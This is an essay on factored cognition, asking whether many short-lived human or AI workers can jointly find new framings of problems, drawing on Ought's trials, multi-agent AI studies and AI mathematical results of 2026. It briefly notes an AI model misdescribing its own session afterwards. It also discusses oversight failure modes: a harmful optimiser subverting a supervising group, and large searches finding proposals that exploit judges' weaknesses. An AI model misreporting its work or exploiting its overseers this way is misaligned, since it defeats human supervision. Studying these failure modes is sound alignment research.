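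Christiano expected that even people with very little time each would eventually arrive at good enough answers. He proposed finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky made different predictions, and trying them. They could not try Hessian-free optimisation itself, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. In the discussion that followed, he forecast that people with some training could learn to break up such a task fairly, without becoming human transistors, and that good demonstrations would appear within a year or two. Two years later he wrote that progress had been much slower than he had hoped.

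He also argued that the scheme can handle anything people can state formally, because workers can pass formal statements around. In his view, intuition helps people reach quickly what they would reach slowly by following formal rules. Mathematicians have formal rules for calculus, so a large enough group could do calculus by following them. But a worker who only follows rules is not very different from the clerk with the table. Christiano saw this, and worried that a group might adopt a theory that made good predictions but was itself a harmful optimiser. He thought such a theory would have to contain reasoning about how to subvert the group, and that the group could find this reasoning by breaking the theory up and inspecting it.

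In the same discussion, Christiano asked a sceptic whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. The sceptic thought that this group, with about 1,900 times as much labour, plausibly could. But the sceptic doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even though they would have about 40,000 times as much labour, assuming a 40-hour week. A scientist with a week can spend a day or two learning what the others have found and still have time to add to it, but ten minutes is too short to catch up.

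Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes two ways of combining short tasks. In iteration, each worker receives the problem and the previous worker's partial answer, and leaves notes for the next. This works only if workers have time to read and write the notes. In recursion, workers ask other workers questions, as the Hughs do in HCH.

Rafael Harth's *Intuition* gives a simple model of how a short working life limits understanding. Harth assumes that people who understand a problem better ask better questions, so that each answer increases their understanding by a fixed fraction *c*. After *t* questions, it has grown by a factor of (1 + *c*)^*t*. A worker who gains 10% from each question but has time for only 20 increases her understanding by a factor of 6.7. A lone thinker who gains only 0.1% from each question but asks 10,000 of them reaches a factor of about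 22,000.

In the same model, a chain of workers who each ask 20 questions makes progress as long as more than about 15% of the understanding survives each handover. If each worker has time for only one question, more than 91% has to survive. Understanding is hardly a single number, and nobody has measured these percentages in real research. Still, the model gives a reason why a group of workers with a week each could succeed where a much larger group with ten minutes each fails.

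### Ramanujan and the street of houses

Shah had a particular puzzle in mind when he raised Ramanujan as a hard case for factored cognition, and *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* gives it in full. The houses on a street are numbered from 1 to *n*, and the house numbers to the left of house *x* have the same total as those to its right. If the street has between 50 and 500 houses, what are *n* and *x*? Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that gave this solution and all the others.

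The numbers to the left of house *x* add up to *x*(*x* − 1)/2. If those to the right do too, then the whole street, including house *x*, adds up to *x*². It also adds up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so

*x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

A manager could now hire 451 clerks, give each one a different value of *n*, and ask whether *n*(*n* + 1)/2 is a perfect square. The clerk with 288 gets 41,616, which is 204². The clerks have solved the puzzle without knowing that it was about a street, but they haven't found Ramanujan's continued fraction, which gives the solutions for streets of any length.

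The four shortest streets that work have *x* equal to 1, 6, 35 and 204. Another clerk might notice that, from the third number on, each is six times the previous number minus the one before that, so 204 is 6 × 35 − 6. This rule also produces every solution. Subtasks can therefore replace Ramanujan's flash of intuition here, provided that somebody thinks to collect the short streets and ask for a pattern.

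*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* doubts that step-by-step reasoning could do this in general. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and mathematicians have since proved almost all of them correct, but none of those mathematicians reasoned as he did. People can check a result without being able to find it. A reply to the piece suggests that his thinking was not wholly different from that of other brilliant mathematicians, so a system that could imitate today's best mathematicians should be able to imitate him too.

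Harth gives a different answer in *Intuition*, based on what he calls "primitives", the steps that people take without seeing the reasoning behind them. Chess masters, for example, have many for judging positions. A manager can't divide a worker's primitives, so factored cognition has to rely on the ones its workers already have or help them form new ones. People seem to form primitives through talent and long experience, often over thousands of hours, so a worker who has an hour can't form new ones.

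In Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, Shah describes a task that would expose this weakness. People who know no differential geometry are asked to solve the last problem in a textbook on the subject, with only ten minutes each, so none of them has time to read the book. Harth later gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to demonstrate something like this, even with 30 minutes per person.

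A manager can avoid some of this difficulty by hiring experts. AI models suit this role well because they form something like primitives during training, and every copy has all of them even if it runs for only a minute. Training supplies the long experience, so it doesn't have to happen again inside each subtask. But an overseer can't see inside a primitive, so the more expert the workers are, the less their overseers can learn by supervising the steps.

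Hiring experts also doesn't provide basic concepts that nobody has yet. Once Joseph Black had separated heat from temperature, students could learn to tell them apart at a glance, but no manager in 1750 could have hired someone who already did. Harth's objection is therefore strongest for reframings that introduce a new basic concept. It doesn't settle whether Black needed years of experience to draw the distinction, or whether a worker who had read a good account of melting ice could have drawn it.

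### The piece that will not split

Wentworth accepts that people can divide much work, as they do on production lines and in competitive markets. But he objects that a plan for solving alignment this way has to divide every subproblem, and then every subproblem of those, and fails if even one piece can't be divided. If a plan has 100 pieces, and each independently has a 99% chance of being divisible, the chance that all of them are divisible is 37%. With 500 pieces, it is less than 1%.

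An engineer who agreed with Wentworth described what such pieces look like in practice. Sometimes the best way to fix a laser problem was to change an algorithm, and the best way to fix a chip problem was to notice that the customers needed something slightly different. Somebody responsible only for the laser would not have thought of the algorithm. In the engineer's experience, a team of ten can design a better device than any one of its members, but only because they constantly explain things to each other.

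The calculation assumes there is only one way to divide the problem, but a group that gets stuck can try another. With ten independent ways, each with a 37% chance of working, at least one works about 99% of the time. This is a fair objection to the calculation when the ways are independent, but if every way of reaching a theory of safe AI requires the same reframing, having ten is no better than having one.

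One could also give the piece that is hard to divide to one very capable worker and divide the rest. This is no longer pure factored cognition, but it keeps much of the safety benefit if the piece is small and somebody can check the result. If the piece is about as large as the problem itself, premise 3 is true in the sense that matters, and dividing the rest gains little.

Wentworth also points to ordinary companies, which he thinks divide intellectual work badly. Shah replied that a bureaucracy of AI copies would have less office politics than a company, because the copies would have the same aims. Developers could also work out an elaborate way of coordinating one copy and then use it for all of them. And the bureaucracy would be far larger than any company, since 100 rounds of training approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents if each agent can ask two subquestions. Wentworth answered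 that real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that nobody has given a good reason to expect this to reverse at enormous sizes. Shah's point about coordination seems the strongest, because it doesn't depend on such sizes. None of his points explains how anyone would choose the subquestions.

### Choosing how to split

The mutilated checkerboard shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a manager who thinks only about placing dominoes divides the board into quarters, gives one to each of four workers, and asks whether dominoes can cover it. Two quarters still have all 16 squares, and their workers say yes. The other two are each missing a corner square, and their workers say no, because 15 is odd.

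If the board had instead lost two corners on the same side, the missing squares would have different colours, and dominoes could cover the rest. But each worker would see the same kind of quarter as before, so the manager would again hear two yeses and two noes. Every answer would be correct in both cases, yet the manager couldn't tell from them whether the whole board could be covered. A manager who already thought in terms of colours would have asked one worker to count the dark squares and another to count the light ones, and would have had the solution within a minute.

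The objection is that dividing the work this way is circular, because the manager needs the right frame to divide the problem well, and the workers were supposed to find that frame.

*My decomposition of the alignment problem* explains that a good split is valuable because it makes the degrees of freedom in a problem add up instead of multiplying. A safe with three dials of 100 positions each has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right number, a thief needs at most 300 tries. This works only if the dials click independently, and researchers often learn which parts of a problem are separate only after they have made a lot of progress on it.

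Harth suspects that finding how to split a problem may be most of the work. When he gets stuck, he says, he wants someone to suggest another angle more than to solve a subproblem for him. While writing his essays on factored cognition, he repeatedly set himself a question and discovered, by trying to answer it, that it made no sense. A manager who has to settle all the questions in advance can't make such discoveries.

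However, a manager may not need to know the right way to split up the problem at the start. Logical induction is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted, such as a claim about a very distant digit of π. According to one account, Scott Garrabrant began inventing it by listing smaller properties that such a method should have. He built systems that had one property each, then systems that combined several, and eventually found one that had them all.

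The finished method works like a market in which prices are probabilities. It sets the prices so that no trader in a certain large class can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The properties follow from this one condition, and no part of the method corresponds to any of the subproblems that led to it.

A subproblem can help people find a new frame even if its answer isn't part of the result, and someone can choose useful subproblems without knowing the frame. This weakens the circularity objection considerably. It gives less support to factored cognition, in which the workers' answers are supposed to combine into the final one. Somebody who knew the early systems still had to see what would give all the properties at once, and that may have taken one mind. Supervision would also be harder, because people who had carefully approved every early system would have to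 start again with the last one.

### Handing out the search for a frame

The best reply to the circularity objection is that the search for a frame can itself be a subtask. A manager could give each worker a short description of the problem and ask only for a new way of looking at it. Christiano suggested something similar for creative insight. A group can collect and test a very large number of guesses in place of one person's inspiration.

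Suppose that workers who aren't geniuses each spend a short time on a problem, and that each has a 0.1% chance of proposing the right frame, independently of the others. The chance that 1,000 workers all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 63%. With 5,000 workers, that chance rises to about 99.3%.

The figure of 0.1% is only an illustration, and in some cases the true figure could be zero. Anyone can understand the checkerboard puzzle in a minute and has some chance of thinking about colours. But five thousand people who had read a one-page summary of electrodynamics in 1900 might have had no chance of proposing that simultaneity is relative. They could have written the words but would have had no reason to. It is also doubtful that attempts by AI would be independent, since thousands of copies of one model may keep making the same few guesses.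 Adding more copies would then achieve very little.

But suppose that the figure is right. The manager with 5,000 workers can expect about five right proposals and 4,995 wrong ones. If the judges approve every right proposal but also approve 1% of the wrong ones by mistake, about 50 false frames will stand beside the five true ones. A manager who picks one of them at random has a 1 in 11 chance of being right. The odds get worse if the right frame is rarer:

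| Chance that a proposal is right | Proposals | Right ones | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 | About 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 5 | About 500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 5 | About 50,000 |

For most of the approved frames to be right, the share of wrong proposals that judges approve must be smaller than the share of all proposals that are right. If a breakthrough is a one-in-a-million idea, the judges must approve fewer than one in a million wrong proposals. Adding workers doesn't relax this requirement, because they produce right and wrong proposals in the same proportion.

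### Recognising a good frame

If a second panel of judges made mistakes independently of the first, it would reduce the 50 false frames to an average of about 0.5 and leave the five true ones. But if ten of the 50 appeal to a misconception that every judge shares, those ten will pass every panel. The judges may also reject the right frame. Einstein rejected nearly correct equations because they seemed to contradict Newton. If each panel has only a 50% chance of approving a true frame, an average of 1.25 of the five will survive two panels.

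Large groups may also select for mistakes. Wentworth points out that when workers pass answers up a tree, they choose the ones that persuade them, whether or not those answers are true. The message that reaches the top could be the most persuasive of an astronomical number, even if everybody was honest. Christiano similarly warned that a huge search for proposals that judges approve of may find one that exploits a weakness in the judges. He pointed out that a group can put much more work into evaluating a proposal than into producing it, and thought the interesting question was whether people can divide that evaluation into small pieces too.

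Mathematics is the most favourable case. If a new frame leads to a proof, a program can check the proof line by line without any view of the whole problem, and it will almost never approve a wrong one. But a frame can take a long time to produce a proof. Grothendieck and his collaborators needed years to develop étale cohomology, and a judge who asked for a proof in the first month would have rejected it. Physics can be harder. No experiment on moving charges could have given a judge a reason to prefer Einstein's special relativity to Lorentz's theory, because the two theories made the same predictions.

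People can still divide some of the judging. To evaluate a theory of gravity, one worker could check that it conserves energy, another that it agrees with Newton where gravity is weak, and another that it gives the right orbit for Mercury. None of them needs to know what the others are doing. Together they can eliminate most bad proposals, as long as the manager has given them the right tests.

Sometimes the test itself needs to change, as when Einstein misunderstood what agreement with Newton required. Checkers who applied his test perfectly would have rejected the right equations. A view of the whole problem seems hardest to do without in such cases, though Einstein had one and still made the mistake.

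Even so, choosing between proposals is usually easier than thinking of them. One or more human experts could do the judging, while AI workers propose frames and do most of the checking. They would need a broad understanding of the problem, but the experts wouldn't have to plan the search. If a single judge needs a year to evaluate each frame, the 55 approved frames will take 55 years. Fifty-five judges could finish in one year, but each would have to understand the whole problem.

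## Experiments in splitting problems among people and AI models

The debate over whether a reframing can be divided among several minds has mostly relied on imaginary clerks and managers. Researchers have also divided real problems, first on paper, then among human volunteers, and recently among AI models.

### Test items that arrive already split

Many intelligence tests include matrix problems, in which a person works out which figure is missing from a grid. People who do well on them tend to do well at many other kinds of thinking, and it isn't obvious why. In *Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Chylinski and colleagues (2017) suspected that the main skill is splitting a problem into parts and attending to each one separately.

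To test this, they simplified the problems until people had very little to remember or combine and no need to be quick. For example, a two-by-two grid might hold three figures and an empty box, with each figure made up of an outline, a stripe and a dot. The outline is a square in the left column and a circle in the right, the stripe is upright in the top row and on its side in the bottom row, and the dot never moves. Anyone who works out the outline, the stripe and the dot one at a time can draw the missing figure. O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues later used a task of this kind with 115 children aged six to ten (*Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood*, 2022). The children saw some problems as an ordinary grid and others already broken down into parts, and drew each answer in a response box.

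In *Cognitive segmentation and fluid intelligence* (MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, 2017), adults with low fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, still did badly on the simplified grids. Scores on this simplified test correlated strongly with scores on the Cattell Culture Fair, a traditional intelligence test. The adults improved greatly when the layout helped them separate the parts, and the paper describes the pre-split problems as "trivially easy".

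This is encouraging for factored cognition, because people who struggled with the whole problem could manage the parts. But it also suggests that the test mostly measured the ability to find the parts, so whoever splits the problem in advance has already done the difficult part. Finding the parts is still far from reframing, because the outline, the stripe and the dot are all visible on the page, and nobody has to invent a new way of describing them.

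### Ten minutes each

In 2018, Ought, the organisation that set out the factored cognition project, tried dividing work among people. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe one of its trials in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. They recruited 103 programmers to work on puzzles from the website Project Euler, such as counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each puzzle needs some mathematical insight and a working program. Each programmer had ten minutes with a shared set of notes and code, then handed over to someone new.

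The players solved four of the 40 puzzles they started, which is a better result than it sounds. They spent about 48 hours, or 72 minutes per puzzle, and Goldhaber and Evans thought that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. Fifteen of the puzzles attracted only a few players. Ought (2018) also noted that some players could not have solved the puzzles alone, and there was no comparison group of people who tried to solve them alone.

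The longest relay is more informative because it had plenty of time. Forty-one players worked on one puzzle, and a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end. Nobody understood the program and found the mistake in ten minutes. On other puzzles, a player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

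Relay players could read the whole puzzle, so the trial tested the effect of working in short turns more than the effect of seeing only part of the problem. Ought's other app, Mosaic, came closer to factored cognition. It arranged questions in a tree, and each person saw only one piece at a time, usually for 90 seconds. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations worked mainly on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. They finished only a few, and splitting up a question that one person could answer in five to ten minutes made it take at least one to two hours.

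Ought expected that the same people could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and warned that the trials had probably not reached the hardest part.

### Splitting the checking instead

In March 2019, Ought switched from having people split up the work of answering a question to having them split up the work of checking an answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that interesting tasks needed enormous trees of sub-questions and that checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

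In the new trials, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, one honest and one trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question started a new round in which a different judge chose between two answers. One tree of questions ran for over two months and was still unfinished after 22 people had worked through 195 assignments.

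Ought had hoped that players would discover good ways of splitting questions by trying to win. They came up with some interesting tactics, but many suited only album reviews. Ought concluded that a few people needed to spend concentrated time finding strategies, and it gave that job to its own staff. It had found that the work of designing the splits was hard to distribute. This mildly supports premise 3, that nobody can assemble a reframing from subtasks, though Ought had tried for only a few months.

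The next trial used simpler trees. An expert read a film review and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that might undermine them. Each judge saw one step of this argument without the review or the other steps. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

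Ought (2020) reports results for 49 claims, about half of them true. The method classified 55% correctly when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they saw quotations, and 69% when they saw the full tree of smaller claims. But Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data, and with other pass marks the full tree did no better than 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

Many of the mistakes came from lost context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The characters were adults, but the critic had called them "kids" and "brats" to be rude, and the supporting quotations included those words. The evidence that they were adults was scattered across the review, so the second expert could not fit it into a short quotation. A judge who read the quotations sensibly would have accepted the false claim, even though every quotation was accurate.

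Rohin Shah, the alignment researcher who raised Ramanujan as a hard case, thinks small trials like these can't show that factored cognition fails. He doesn't expect a few people with no extra tricks to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they haven't read. He doubts that Ought expected it either, since from early on it had discussed much larger trees in which software would do some of the splitting and reuse old answers. In his view, Ought picked tasks where success would support a case for safety, and failure on them is weak evidence about whether the approach could work at scale.

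That seems right about the failures, but it also means trials with people were never likely to settle the question. A tree with a million workers is feasible with AI but not with volunteers on a weekday evening.

### A million moves without a mistake

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg along the way. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With *D* disks the shortest solution has 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Language models that tried to write out the whole solution usually failed beyond five or six disks.

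Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for every move. Each call received a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position, both of which went to the next call.

A model that is right 99.9% of the time would still make about a thousand mistakes in a million moves, so the researchers had several calls vote on each one. A move won once it was three votes ahead of every alternative. If each call is right with probability *p* and the required lead is *k*, then even if all the wrong answers agree with one another, the vote picks the right move with probability

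1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

For *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion times, so the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. Voting works only if different calls tend to make different mistakes, so the researchers threw out very long or badly formatted answers, which they took as signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. One move needed 18 rounds of voting, but the system finished without an error.

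Each call to the model handled only one move, but together the calls completed a task that the same model could not have done in a single call. Meyerson and colleagues also argue that tiny tasks are safer, because people can audit them easily and small models can do them. This is close to what supporters of factored cognition hoped for.

But the strategy was in every prompt. The researchers put it there to separate carrying out a plan from having the insight behind it. They acknowledge that the method depends on somebody finding small enough steps, and that for some important problems such steps may not exist or may take too much computation to find. In a preliminary version, some model calls proposed ways to split a task and others voted on the proposals. The results on multiplying long numbers were promising, but people worked out how to split long multiplication centuries ago, and the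 method appears many times in language models' training data.

The research group EleutherAI had seen a similar contrast with GPT-3, a much older model. When it asked GPT-3 to evaluate functions defined in terms of other functions, splitting the job into separate queries raised accuracy from 2.8% to 22% on the easiest version. On multiple-choice word problems, where the model first had to decide what to calculate, it scored close to the 20% expected from guessing even after it was shown worked solutions. EleutherAI suspected that those solutions left out the conceptual leaps.

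### When a team does worse than one agent

Most work with AI agents has no strategy that fits in a prompt. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools and about the same total computation. In some teams, the agents never communicated and the system simply joined their outputs. Other teams had a coordinator, discussed the task among themselves, or did both.

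| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

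The changes are relative. In financial analysis, for example, the best teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. Averaged over all tasks and team types, splitting the problems made almost no difference (−0.3%).

Analysts can study a company's official filings, news coverage and operations separately, and a coordinator can then combine their findings. Splitting up the work was less useful for making a wall in Minecraft, which involves looking up the recipe, putting six blocks in the right places and crafting the wall. In a team of three agents, one looked up the recipe, another checked the inventory and the third made the wall. The first two jobs were pointless because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, and the messages between agents used computation that the team needed for thinking.

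Kim and colleagues gave financial analysis and Minecraft planning almost equal complexity scores, 0.41 and 0.42. They conclude that the important difference is whether each step depends on the ones before it. But every move in the Towers of Hanoi depends on the previous one, and splitting still worked extremely well. The handover between workers may matter more, since each worker on the Hanoi puzzle received everything it needed in a few lines. Sequential work can be divided if the handover is short and complete.

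The losses may matter less for safety than they appear to. Because the budgets were equal, each member of a team had less computation than an agent working alone. A laboratory that split work in order to supervise it might be willing to use ten times as much computation. The teams also had at most four agents, and the strongest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have overtaken. On the other hand, teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that still holds, developers will have less reason to split work as models improve, except for safety. The 45% figure is rough, because it comes from a statistical model that explained only about 37% of the variation in results held back for testing.

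In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents divided up the work of building web applications. The amount of text each agent processed fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose. This suggests that adding agents can soon create extra work for all of them, though it doesn't measure the quality of the applications.

### Separating judgement from execution

A manager could have one person or AI model make all the decisions and others carry them out, instead of dividing the problem into equal pieces. One model might design experiments and draw the conclusions while another only runs them. Einstein did something similar when he and Besso divided up the Mercury calculation.

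But this wouldn't split up the judgement, because the model in charge would see every result and could change direction at any time, as a discoverer must according to premise 3. Even if this worked very well, we couldn't learn from it whether ten models, each seeing a tenth of the results, would choose worse experiments.

Judging untested research ideas is still hard for models. Anthropic built a benchmark, TASTE, from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic estimates that human researchers would agree with the benchmark 77% of the time. A model running experiments could learn from each one before choosing the next, but a model taking TASTE has only the written proposals. A manager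 choosing among thousands of proposed frames would often have only written proposals too.

### Asking divided workers for a new frame

Splitting a problem has worked best when somebody knew the parts beforehand, as with the matrix problems, the Hanoi moves and the financial reports. It has worked badly when workers needed context that nobody had passed on. The evidence supports little beyond this, because hardly any of these experiments required a new way of describing the problem. The Project Euler puzzles may sometimes have needed one, but nobody recorded whether they did.

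A direct test would need problems that look ordinary but have no practical solution under the obvious description. The mutilated checkerboard itself would be useless, since AI models have read the answer. Experimenters could invent new puzzles of that type, or use discoveries made after a model's training ended. Each problem should come with a file of background material too long for one of the small workers to read. The experimenters would then give the same model and the same total computation to four groups:

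| Group | What a worker sees | Who chooses the questions |
|---|---|---|
| One thinker | The whole file | The same thinker |
| Relay | The problem, the latest notes and any pages it asks for | Each worker, for the next |
| Fragments with a manager | One question and a page or two | A manager who has read the whole file |
| Fragments only | One question and a page or two | Other workers who have seen equally little |

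If the fragments-only group found new frames, premise 3 would be false in the sense that matters for safety. If fragments worked only with a fully informed manager, the premise would hold, but a laboratory would know to concentrate its supervision on the manager. A failure to find new frames would be stronger evidence if the experimenters repeated the test with ten and then a hundred times the computation and saw no improvement, which would answer Shah's objection to small trials.

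Whoever writes the workers' instructions must not know the solution, or they may include a hint as strong as labeling a checkerboard's squares "bread" and "butter". Some fragment workers should also receive the new frame at the start. If they still fail, the difficulty lies in using the frame rather than finding it.

The hardest thing to control would be the effect of the model's training. A worker that sees one page may supply the frame from a similar problem in its training data. The experimenters could check for this by showing single pages to fresh copies of the model and counting how often the right idea comes up unprompted.

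## What the AI discoveries of 2026 show

A fair test of reframing needs problems whose answers were not available to any AI model. In 2026, AI systems settled several such problems in mathematics that had been open for decades. These projects were not designed as experiments, so they have no comparison groups, and the companies that ran them chose what to publish. Still, we can ask whether each result needed a new description of the problem, and whether it came from one line of thought or many separate pieces of work.

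### From 41.6% to 67.2%

The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. Its zeros are the inputs at which it equals 0, and they govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis of 1859 states that every zero, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, has real part 1/2 and so lies on one vertical line. Mathematicians could not prove this for every zero, so they tried to prove it for as large a share as possible, and had reached 41.6%.

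In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of its model Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude came up with 650 ideas and tried them, but none worked. Sumner asked it to try again. This time it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, separate runs of the model that each worked on part of the task. They ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. Sumner mostly sent encouragement.

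The ideas Claude used were already published. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying how the zeros are spaced along the line, but using them required assuming that the hypothesis was true. More recently Aryan, and then Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, found ways to use the techniques without that assumption. Claude combined their results with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000.

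The proof counts zeros by counting directions in a quadratic form. A quadratic form is an expression such as *x*² − *y*², which is positive if you move along *x* and negative along *y*. Claude used a much larger form that goes back to André Weil. In this form, zeros on the line produce positive directions and zeros off the line produce negative ones. Claude then bounded the number of directions with an inequality that needs only two totals. By the simplest inequality of this kind, a list of numbers that add up to 10 and whose squares add up to 20 must contain at least 10²/20 = 5 nonzero numbers. Claude could calculate the totals it needed from the primes, so it could learn about the zeros collectively without locating any of them.

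Anthropic's explanation singles out one step, the "courage to treat the entire space", which meant considering positive and negative directions together and allowing the form to be non-diagonal. A diagonal form contains only squares. The form 2*xy* is not diagonal, and someone who examines the directions separately can misjudge it. It is zero whenever *x* or *y* is zero, so two workers who each varied one variable and kept the other at zero would find nothing. But it equals 2 when *x* and *y* are both 1, and −2 when *x* is 1 and *y* is −1, so it has one positive direction and one negative one, which neither worker could have found.

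If Anthropic is right about this step, it was a small reframing, close to the constraint relaxation that solves matchstick equations: Claude dropped one restriction and kept the rest of the problem. But Anthropic wrote the explanation after the answer was known, and qualified it with "in some sense". Some of the papers that Claude combined were also fairly new, so earlier mathematicians may have been held back more by missing mathematics than by a lack of courage. Claude's recollections can't resolve this, since it later misdescribed its own session in two places. Anthropic did publish detailed transcripts of the run, which are a better record than historians have for Einstein in 1905.

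Claude also changed the question. Sumner had asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude found the new bound while attempting one. Someone limited to the original question would have had nothing to report.

It is less clear how much the subagents contributed to the idea. Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* says they did the vetting. Anthropic credits them with going much deeper than the first attempt had, but most of the jobs it lists are also checking. The subagents refereed one another's work and, once there was a result, looked for counterexamples, downloaded 54 papers to see whether it was already known, and proved it again from scratch. The coordinating run received their reports and could change the plan. This resembles the arrangement in which workers with fragments report to a manager who has read the whole file.

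The second attempt used 60 subagents, but it also ran for longer and came after 650 failures that Claude could learn from. Nobody tested a single agent with the same amount of computation, so it would be a mistake to conclude that 60 subagents succeeded where one thinker had failed.

The number theorist James Maynard, whose sieve had transformed the work on prime gaps, told Scientific American that he saw no pathway from these methods to the Riemann hypothesis. Even showing that 100% of the zeros lie on the critical line would not prove it, because there could still be exceptions too rare to affect the percentage. Perfect squares are this rare among the whole numbers. They make up one in a thousand of the numbers up to a million, and their share falls towards zero as you count higher, yet there are infinitely many of them. Anthropic didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof either.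 Three months later, Claude helped to prove the hypothesis by a different route.

### A synthesis of known ideas

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results. The most important was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which keeps the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function at least a fixed distance away from real part 1. The full Riemann hypothesis puts them all on a single line, but most of its consequences follow from the weaker version, according to the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł.

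Mathematicians had long expected that proving the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would require new concepts. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Alexander Dunn calls the AI's proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof relied partly on techniques that he and Radziwiłł had pioneered.

This is strong evidence that a major problem can be solved without a new basic concept, such as the distinction between heat and temperature. It is weaker evidence that nobody reframed the problem, because a reframing can also be a synthesis of well-known ideas. The colour argument for the mutilated checkerboard and Frey's link between Fermat's equation and modular forms are both examples. Quanta Magazine writes that the proof revealed hidden connections between old concepts, and such a connection can be a new description of the problem.

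Less is known about how OpenAI's system found the proof. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of the 377 results came from a single prompt, but does not say whether this one did. Even if it did, we would not learn much from that, because a system can respond to one prompt by starting a hundred copies of itself.

Another result in the same release has been easier to study. L-functions are relatives of the zeta function, and number theorists feared that some of them might have a Landau–Siegel zero, a real zero very close to 1. Andrew Granville and others had spent decades trying to rule this out. OpenAI's system proved that no such zeros exist, and within weeks mathematicians were competing to simplify the argument. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how Ben Green reached an elegant version through conversations with OpenAI's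 Astra model, adding that "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, tried to use more elementary methods, which shortened a later version to three pages.

So for decades experts missed an argument that fits on three pages and uses mostly classical mathematics. A bad representation can make people miss a short argument, as it does with the checkerboard. But the number of possible three-page arguments is also enormous, and a system that tries far more of them than any person could may find a good one by searching.

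### Multiplicity for whole numbers

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic who had helped to check the August result, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. They had also proved the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study how primes are distributed among sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

Their proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for the problem Weil had studied, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Suppose you want to show that an equation has few solutions. You construct a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, so there can be at most *D* solutions, but this limit is usually too high to be useful. Stepanov improved it by making each zero count several times. The polynomial (*x* − 1)³, for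 example, has a triple zero at 1. If the polynomial has a zero of multiplicity *M* at each of the *N* solutions, then

*N* × *M* ≤ *D*.

With a degree of 1,000 and a multiplicity of 10, there can be at most 100 solutions.

Multiplicity has a clear meaning for polynomials. At a triple zero, the polynomial and its first two derivatives all equal zero. Whole numbers don't have derivatives, so using Stepanov's method on the primes required a substitute for multiplicity. Grothendieck and Serre had faced a similar problem when they needed something like holes for scattered points.

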